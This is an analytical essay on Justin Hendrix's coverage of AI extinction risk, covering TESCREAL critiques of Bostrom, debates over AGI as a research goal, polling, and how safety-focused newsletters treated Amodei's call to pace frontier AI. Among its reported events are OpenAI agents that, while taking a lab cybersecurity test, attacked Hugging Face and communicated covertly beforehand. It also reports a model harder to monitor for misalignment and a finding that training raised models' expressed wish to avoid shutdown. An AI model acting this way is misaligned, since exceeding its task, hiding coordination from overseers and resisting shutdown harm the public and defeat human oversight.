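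Bostrom's papers support Torres on most of this. His 2002 definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." One of his four categories, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", which means coming close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. It also defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as a species. Under the 2013 definition, if everyone lived contentedly for a billion years with today's technology, that would be an existential catastrophe of the kind Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. He added that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology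 "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Metcalf overstates Bostrom's view. Bostrom was worried that humans would permanently lose the chance to become something more, not that they would continue to exist. He also thought such losses, or "crunches", much less likely than extinction and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking. In 2013 he argued for keeping options open, because we may be deeply uncertain about what we ultimately want. That conflicts with Torres's suggestion, in calling the TESCREAL vision "a kind of tyranny", that Bostrom insists on a single future. However, all his options involve far more technology, so they may not offer much to people who want less of it.

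The dispute over definitions matters little in most debates about AI policy, because nearly anybody would call it an existential catastrophe if an AI killed everyone and left nothing of value behind. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its examples, and people don't have to be transhumanists to dislike both. The definition would matter if a government proposed to ban AGI forever, because a strict reader of Bostrom might consider the ban itself an existential catastrophe, while Torres might consider it a safeguard.

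Bostrom's arithmetic shows why critics fear what longtermists might sacrifice. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ people could still live. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. A number that large could outweigh almost any present need. Bostrom stated his assumptions, including that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place. He drew from them a rule to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but called it a rule of thumb "at best".

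Defenders of longtermism complain that Torres's quotations leave out such qualifications. In an earlier essay, Torres cited Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority "one, two, three and four" but omitted the opening words, which limited the claim to "standard utilitarians". The omission is serious because it turns an inference from one moral theory into general advice. But it doesn't answer criticism of Bostrom's definition, whose wording is plain enough.

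Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on the arithmetic. People who worry about AI generally think the danger is substantial and close, so they don't need such numbers, and the large effective altruist funders give to present as well as future people. Brennan sees the real disagreement as a factual one about whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years. People who think it might will worry more about AI, and those who don't will worry more about climate change.

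### Money, fellowships and an inward-looking field

Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits tied to effective altruism and longtermism put $10 million a year into fellowships in Congress, and he wondered how much room that left for other views. Ahmed described computer science professors who took money from the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's grant program, to skip a semester's teaching and do research. They saw it as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideas motivated it. She and her colleagues had also found forum posts in which people advised each other not to mention their links to effective altruism.

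Her evidence comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which she wrote with several colleagues. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and ask how its members keep it going. To find out, they analyzed four of its activities:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
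- prize competitions.

The study can show how the community recruits people and spreads its ideas, but not that the community crowds out others, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics, in depth. To show that, somebody would need to find congressional offices that would have hired a different kind of adviser, or good proposals that lost their funding. Metcalf himself said that most work in AI is already practical and grounded, but he thinks it lacks the money, attention and coherence of the TESCREAL movement.

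Ahmed's claim that the community is insular is better supported. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* concedes that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths. Brennan isn't persuaded by complaints about fundraising and courting influential people, since every social movement does both. But Ahmed also wants the community to disclose its funding, as researchers do when the tobacco industry pays them. A congressional office should know who pays its fellows, whether or not they have taken anyone's job.

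### Is AGI the wrong goal?

Burrell proposed ordinary engineering instead of another utopia. People would start with a problem in a particular field, such as diagnosing a disease, and build a tool for that alone, which would give them a much better chance of understanding and controlling it. Gebru and Torres make a related argument that a developer can test a diagnostic tool against the diseases it should detect, but nobody can write adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to do anything.

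This part of the TESCREAL paper has held up best. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were only supposed to solve a set of cybersecurity challenges. The argument also doesn't depend on any theory about eugenics, and an AI safety researcher could accept all of it. It is less helpful on what to do now that general-purpose systems exist and companies are racing to improve them. Brennan says Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and objects that Torres doesn't explain how anyone would enforce it. In practice, that position is close to Yudkowsky's. Burrell assured Hendrix that nobody in the special issue wanted to stop building technology, but Brennan quotes an older essay in which Torres proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation."

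In the podcast *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) discussed a version of the argument meant for researchers with Eryk Salvaggio, Margaret Mitchell and Borhane Blili-Hamelin. The guests had co-written *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which calls for more specific goals, a wider range of approaches and the inclusion of more disciplines and communities. Mitchell described an "illusion of consensus" in which people talk about AGI as if everyone agreed on what it is and that it is good, while other aims, such as technology that assists people, are overlooked. Blili-Hamelin admitted that every scientific failing they list also occurs in AI research unrelated to AGI, and had been surprised by how thoughtful much of the writing on AGI was. Their criticism is that a vague goal makes existing bad habits worse, which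 is easier to defend than a claim about anyone's ideology.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender focus more on how the vagueness of the term "AGI" helps people in power. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that such a vague promise lets leaders put off hard problems. California's governor, for instance, had suggested that AI could solve homelessness. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives had just passed.

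They treat the promise and the threat of AGI as one myth, though the two lead to very different laws. Hope of abundance helped win support for a ban on state rules, while fear of extinction leads Yudkowsky to want the research halted. One of their examples is also out of date. They listed "doing science autonomously" among the inflated expectations people have of programs that predict words, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

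Becker told Hendrix in April 2025 that AGI would not arrive within four years "in a meaningful way". That forecast also looks overconfident given the progress since then, though the deadline is still more than two years off and "AGI" is loose enough for both sides to claim they were right. He also complained that many believers in endless growth forget its physical limits. If energy use grew by 3% a year, he said, people would need the sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years. Some executives may forget those limits, but Bostrom discusses them in both of his papers.

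Altman had suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for help with climate change. Becker answered that the main obstacle is political persuasion, which a machine could overcome only by taking over the world. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI comes, but it separates technology from politics too sharply. He admits that some useful technology is missing, such as a good way to pull carbon out of the air. Technology can also reduce the need for persuasion by making clean energy cheaper, and Brennan points out that solar power has improved massively since 2021.

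## What does Justin Hendrix himself say, and how does his coverage compare with safety-focused outlets?

Torres, Becker and the other podcast guests were giving their own views. Hendrix made his clearest statement about extinction in a June 2023 report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or audio on request). New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published the report within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning.

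### The 2023 report

Barrett and Hendrix (2023), in *Safeguarding AI*, described eight risks:

- companies releasing models too early and keeping too much about them secret
- more convincing disinformation
- easier cyberattacks on banks, power plants and other vital institutions
- fraud tailored to individual victims
- leaks of personal information from training data
- bias and hate speech
- "hallucination", in which a model makes up facts or sources
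- further decline of the news business.

The list does not include extinction. Barrett and Hendrix wrote that large language models "in and of themselves" do not threaten humankind, and that it was too early to call generative AI the precursor to killer robots. They also made a short version of the distraction argument, writing that "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand." For support, they quoted Cal Newport, who accepted that superintelligent AI might be a looming threat but was sure it would not be a language model.

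Barrett and Hendrix did not dismiss the danger, though. Their passage on existential risk cites Sam Bowman, an NYU computer scientist then working at Anthropic, who wrote that developers who build larger models are "buying a mystery box" because they cannot predict what the models will be able to do. Bowman and his colleagues had also found that training a model on human ratings could make it express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Barrett and Hendrix noted that no model could yet resist shutdown, but that the same tendency would be far more troubling in a future system that could act in the physical world. They asked why designers who could not explain existing models should be trusted to keep going and perhaps build a machine "capable of going rogue."

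They argue that regulating present harms is the best preparation for any extreme ones. This is a claim about what to do first, so even a reader who thinks extinction is quite likely could accept it. Whether the approach works depends on how much the rules for present harms overlap with those needed for extreme ones.

Some of the recommendations do overlap. Barrett and Hendrix asked companies to disclose their data sources and safety tests, do most of their testing before release, label AI-generated content and work out why their models behave as they do. They asked the government to enforce existing laws, give the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency more power over digital industries, require more transparency, pass a privacy law and pay for public research computing. An expert agency and engineers who understood their own models would be useful against almost any danger from AI. But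 a privacy law, labels on AI-generated content or a rule against biased hiring software would not help stop a model from escaping its developers' control.

The advice about testing assumes that the lab is a safe place to keep new products, a flaw that was hard to see in 2023. They wrote that in an ideal world, companies would keep new products in the lab until they had made them safe, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test in the lab. Newport's reassurance also now looks mistaken, because the agents in that attack ran on language models.

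Barrett and Hendrix's judgment of the companies has held up better. All the leading developers said they favored regulation or thought it inevitable, yet none planned to slow down without it. Barrett and Hendrix attributed this to profits. They granted that the calls for regulation might be genuine but warned that support might waver "once specific proposals are on the table", as it did the next year over California's SB 1047. They also suggested that bipartisan fear of a malevolent superintelligence might make lawmakers more willing to compromise. If so, talk of extinction would help pass a law, contrary to the distraction argument.

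The two repeated the thesis in an op-ed for The Hill, *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*. It opens with Altman's prediction that AI will be the greatest technology yet and contrasts this with a poll from a Yale summit, in which 42% of chief executives said they were concerned that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The op-ed keeps the report's statement that chatbots themselves don't threaten humanity and its concession to readers who worry about later systems. It omits the mystery box and the machine going rogue, so someone who read only the op-ed would think Hendrix less worried than he appears in the report. That September he discussed AI regulation at a live event for Emerson Collective (2023), whose summary of the recording mentions the EU's AI Act, American efforts and relations with China, but not extinction.

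### Remarks in interviews

Interviews are weaker evidence of what Hendrix thinks. An interviewer may raise a view he doesn't hold, or leave a doubtful claim unchallenged because he wants to hear the rest. Hendrix's best-known remarks also mean something different in context.

Hendrix's "follow the money" remark comes from the end of the May 2024 podcast about TESCREAL. Torres had just told policymakers that the people screaming about AI doom were largely responsible for the race to build AGI. Hendrix replied that following the money is always good advice, and that policymakers might also "follow the ideas back to their root". He was stressing ideology rather than money, so the remark is poor evidence that he thinks companies invented the fear of extinction to get rich.

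Hendrix did not challenge some strong claims in that conversation. Torres said that even the most extreme doomers want AGI as soon as possible, and no one mentioned that Yudkowsky wants the research stopped indefinitely. Shazeda Ahmed spoke of the "manufactured urgency of AI safety" and said that instructions for making bioweapons have been online since the internet began. In September 2026, Hendrix linked to a BBC report that Anthropic had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons with its AI. A blocked attempt doesn't show that the AI would have helped much, but it makes the subject harder to dismiss.

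The "suicide pact" remark, from the April 2025 interview with Adam Becker, is about climate change. Becker had described how Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted to use even more energy to reach AGI quickly and then let AGI fix the climate. Hendrix said this was "almost like suicide pact" with the machines. He revealed more about his attitude to the industry when Becker mentioned Altman's forecast that AGI would arrive within four years. Hendrix replied, "Well, they'll say it's here." He also said that he tries to talk his students out of the belief that engineering can solve social problems.

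All the guests on these two episodes were critics of the industry's ideas about AGI, and so were the three he interviewed about AGI as a research goal. Nobody from the AI safety community was there to answer them. This suggests he sympathized with the critics, though it is also normal to invite authors to discuss their critical book or journal issue.

### After the summer of 2026

By September 2026, Hendrix was covering AI safety as urgent news. On September 11 he moderated a panel in Washington, which he published as *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). He opened by reading headlines he had picked almost at random. Two were about Iran and the Houthis using Anthropic's AI for military purposes, one was about OpenAI's "rogue" hack, and two were about warnings of extinction or doomsday. He then asked the panelists what they would tell Congress to do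 right now.

The panel was more varied than his podcasts. The panelists were Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies; Miro Plueckebaum of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations; and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force officer. Duffy wanted Americans to know who finances AI, and complained that officials had rushed the permits for a data center in Memphis that harmed its neighbors. According to Hendrix's summary, Plueckebaum talked about tools for checking whether laboratories and governments do what they claim, and Kak warned that the crisis might produce "checkbox certification" in place of real oversight. The event's organizers had invited Hendrix to help moderate, so the range of guests is only limited evidence about him.

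In his September 27 newsletter, Hendrix reported Altman's warning at the UN about losing control to AI without mocking it. He put it below Secretary-General António Guterres's warning of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. He also listed some of that week's articles, including one by Jenny Domino and Jen Weedon on AI's current effects on people and their rights, and one by Elisabeth Siegel on the lack of any independent way to verify AI companies' claims.

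On October 13 Hendrix compared five national polls. He began with the intrusions by AI agents and presented the calls for a slower pace as a response to them.

| Poll (2026) | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | Slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
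| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Hendrix printed each question in full. Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what companies should do, little more than a week apart, and their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and a point at which to start again, which probably explains much of the gap. The Fox News poll found a majority uneasy in January, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the summer's incidents can't have created that unease. None of the five questions mentions extinction, and people who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

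His tone did change. In 2023 he and Barrett treated a rogue machine as a question for later systems, but in September 2026 he wrote of a crisis moment in which the "destabilizing effects" of unconstrained AI products were becoming apparent. The format may explain part of the change, since a writer reports other people's alarm in a weekly newsletter and argues a case in a policy report. He still kept some of his old distance, putting "doomsday" in quotation marks and describing AI executives and developers as "expressing their vivid imaginations". He gave no opinion on how likely extinction is.

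### How four outlets treated Amodei's call to slow down

The 2023 report quoted Amodei as an example of the industry's "unsettling detachment". He had told a conference that a company could build a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it, and called this "exciting and a little scary". Three years later he thought the industry should slow down, partly because of a cyberattack that nobody had ordered.

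In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He believes a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones in that attack, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

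He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
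3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares using them for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

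Transformer, the *AI Safety Newsletter* and Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack newsletter all treat extinction risk as a central concern, which makes them useful comparisons with Hendrix. Transformer belongs to Tarbell, which also gives journalists grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for work on AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*. Both Tarbell and the Center have received support from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Tech Policy Press relies mainly on foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, so it, Tarbell and the Center for AI Safety all have donors with an interest in the subject.

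The closest match for Hendrix's September 13 newsletter is *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published two days later. The other comparisons are looser because Hashim's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* is about an essay Amodei had published earlier in 2026, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is about the sequel of November 30.

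| Writer | Outlet | Where the piece starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrix | Tech Policy Press | Who sets the pace? |
| Hiscott and Hendrycks | *AI Safety Newsletter* | Why public attention to AI risk has surged |
| Hashim | Transformer | If the danger is so extreme, why are the proposals so timid? |
| Mowshowitz | His own newsletter | What concrete steps does pacing require? |

The writers also featured different people. Hendrix quoted Amodei's main sentences, noted that Altman and Musk had endorsed them, and gave his longest quotation to David Sacks. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and said METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff meant it was not independent. Hendrix then turned to Trump, who said he was unconcerned, and to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who thought the companies, not Congress, were responsible for making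 AI safe. Hiscott and Hendrycks began with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz quoted Amodei's text and responded to it. His main complaint about the opening was that Amodei asserted, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Hendrix and the safety-focused outlets differ most in how they treat the technical danger. Hendrix reported all three of Amodei's steps but neither of his two reasons. He mentioned the Hugging Face attack and an earlier one by OpenAI agents as part of the week's news. But he blamed the crisis on "releasing these products into the world without constraints", which fits only some of the cases. Iran and the Houthis misused products that anyone could buy, whereas OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. A reader who relied on his newsletter would know what Amodei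 wanted but might well conclude that stricter rules on releasing products would be enough.

The safety-focused outlets gave more detail on how the risks could arise. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the agents' secret communication before the attack in August. In the September issue, Hiscott and Hendrycks followed the Coxon story with concerns that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor for misaligned behavior. Mowshowitz devoted a section to Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a term Hendrix doesn't use in his account of the September essay.

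Tech Policy Press published the most direct attack on corporate power, though other outlets also covered the subject. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) summarized the piece for his own readers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale.

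The Center for AI Safety took up the same complaint two months later. The day before Anthropic's share sale, it led a public statement against the company that more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported both the statement and the sale, which raised more than $81 billion. The center's newsletter is partly advocacy, since it was covering the center's own campaign. Even so, people who believe in extinction risk attacked an AI company just as it was about to raise this money, which counts against the view that talk of extinction simply serves the industry.

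Hashim, who is in the safety camp, made a related point. He wrote that by proposing so little, Amodei made it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor." Hashim fears that people will ignore a true warning and Karpf fears that they will trust Amodei, but both want something stronger than his word.

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic faced no penalty for breaking its promise, although he wanted governments to impose the same duty on his rivals. Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "cannot be" aligned. If Sacks is right that lawsuits and nervous customers punish reckless companies,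 the two align up to a point. Beyond that point, safety costs a company more than it earns, and it would take a law to make the company keep paying for it.

Here the outlets largely agree. In Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim treated outside audits, which Illinois had just written into law, as the least that safety advocates should accept in a federal deal. Hashim listed accredited auditors, safety standards and compulsory testing of models as possible next steps for the states. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim wanted Washington to start building the capacity to govern AI and worried that waiting for a better bill would lose time. Barrett and Hendrix wanted something close to this from a stronger federal regulator in 2023, though they trusted voluntary action more than Karpf does. They thought the discussion should begin with "more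 vigorous self-regulation", because companies could act without waiting for Congress.

The remaining disagreement is about what an inspector should look for. An inspector following Barrett and Hendrix's list would check for bias, leaked personal data and false medical advice, while one following the *AI Safety Newsletter* would check whether a model was hiding what it did. One inspector with full access could do both. Kak's warning about checkbox certification applies in either case, because a law can require a company to hire an auditor without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.
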